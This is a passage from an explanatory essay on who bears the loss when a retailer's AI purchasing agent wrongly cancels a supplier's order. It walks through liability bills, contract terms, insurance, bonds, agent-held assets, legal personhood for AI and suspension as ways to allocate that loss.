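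Even if the bill passed, it would not help the supplier, because the retailer's agent did not hack anything. Hawley is also a sponsor of the broader AI LEAD Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* describes the act as creating a new federal right to bring product liability claims over harm from AI systems. According to the committee's one-page summary, private parties could sue developers over defective designs or a failure to warn. The supplier would have difficulty showing that its loss came from a defect in the AI system and not from how the retailer chose to use it.

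### Moving the loss by contract

Companies can avoid some of this exposure by contract. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the biggest AI providers now states in its commercial terms that business customers are "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. A similar term between the data firm and the retailer would not reduce the supplier's claim against the retailer, but would affect who had a reason to prevent the next error.

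Suppose the supplier has a 50 per cent chance of recovering its loss, and the data firm could prevent the mix-up for £500 a year by matching names as well as account numbers. If the retailer can pass its expected cost of £20,000 on to the data firm, the data firm will spend the £500. If the contract makes the retailer solely responsible, the data firm has no financial reason to act, unless it fears losing the retailer's business. The retailer will then spend £6,000 a year reviewing cancellations to prevent an error that the data firm could prevent for £500.

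The supplier's own contract with the retailer can do more damage. If it capped damages at £5,000, the retailer would expect to pay only £2,500 and would skip the review. A small supplier can rarely negotiate such a cap away. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in a company's standard terms, but the supplier would have to go to court to find out whether the cap holds. Lawmakers can also forbid such terms in advance. A New York law on AI companion chatbots for minors, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, voids contract terms that waive liability, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026).

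### Insurance

Insurance makes the supplier more likely to be paid, but it can remove the retailer's reason to be careful. At a 50 per cent chance of recovery, an insurer would expect to pay out £20,000 a year and would charge somewhat more. If the premium stayed the same whether or not the retailer reviewed its cancellations, the review would cost £6,000 and save the retailer nothing.

The insurer can restore the incentive by making the retailer pay the first part of any claim. If that part were £10,000, the retailer would expect to pay £5,000 and would still skip the review. Above £12,000, the review would cost less than the retailer's expected payment. The insurer could instead offer a discount of more than £6,000 to firms that review cancellations, which it could afford because the review saves it £20,000 in expected claims. It might also require the retailer to keep proper logs, though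 it would have some reason not to, since logs can help claimants win.

Insurers may prefer to avoid the risk altogether. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, including those that protect company directors. Other firms sell policies specifically for AI failures. Armilla, for example, offers one backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London.

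An exclusion puts the loss back on the retailer, which gives a large retailer more reason to take care. It can give less reason to a small company that couldn't pay a £40,000 claim anyway. The supplier might win in court, but the company could then go bankrupt.

### Bonds, assets and legal personhood

A company with only £5,000 can't lose more than £5,000, whatever a court orders. At a 50 per cent chance of recovery it would expect to pay £2,500, so it would skip the review. The law could require deployers to post a bond, which is money or a guarantee that victims can claim against. US freight brokers, who arrange for trucking companies to carry other people's goods, must keep $75,000 in a bond or trust fund for this purpose. A bond of more than £12,000 would make the review worthwhile for the small company, and one of £40,000 would cover the supplier's whole loss.

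The deployer bears the loss if it put up the money. A guarantor that pays the supplier will normally demand repayment from the deployer, so it has good reason to check how the deployer runs its agent before providing the bond.

Some proposals would give assets to the agent. Suppose the purchasing agent has its own account with £40,000 in it, and a court orders the agent to pay the supplier. If the retailer funded the account and can withdraw whatever is left, the retailer bears the loss, just as it would with a bond. If the retailer has permanently given up the money, it loses nothing more when the agent pays, so the threat of such an order no longer affects the retailer's behaviour.

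The agent might become more cautious if its instructions included a warning that a wrongful cancellation would cost it £40,000. The same warning would presumably work just as well if the account were empty, so the effect would come from the instructions. Making the payment would not change what the agent did in its next run unless someone also updated its memory, instructions or training. A penalty therefore needs to influence the people who can make those updates.

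Future agents may have more to lose. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems with goals of their own should be able to own property, make contracts and bring claims for damages. With these rights, a system would have something to lose by attacking people and something to gain by trading with them. This could work for a system that planned years ahead and wanted to keep its property, but not for a purchasing agent that runs for 12 minutes and has no use for money once it finishes.

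Giving an AI agent legal personhood could reduce the exposure of the business that uses it. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but by 2020 it had concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. If the purchasing agent were a separate legal person with £5,000, and the retailer were not liable for its debts, the supplier would bear at least £35,000 of its loss. The retailer would benefit from the agent's work without the risk. If the law prevented this by keeping the retailer liable, the agent's personhood would add little for the supplier.

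Lawmakers face a similar difficulty when they impose duties on software. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes a draft bill that Senator Mark Warner released in June 2026. The bill would give AI agents fiduciary duties to consumers, meaning that they would have to put the consumer's interests first. An agent that broke such a duty could not itself pay for the harm, so a consumer would need a claim against the company that provided the agent.

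A court or regulator could also order the retailer to suspend the agent until it had fixed the problem. Present agents show no sign of being deterred by suspension, but the retailer would lose whatever the agent was saving it each day. For a retailer too large to notice a £40,000 payment, suspension might be the more expensive penalty.
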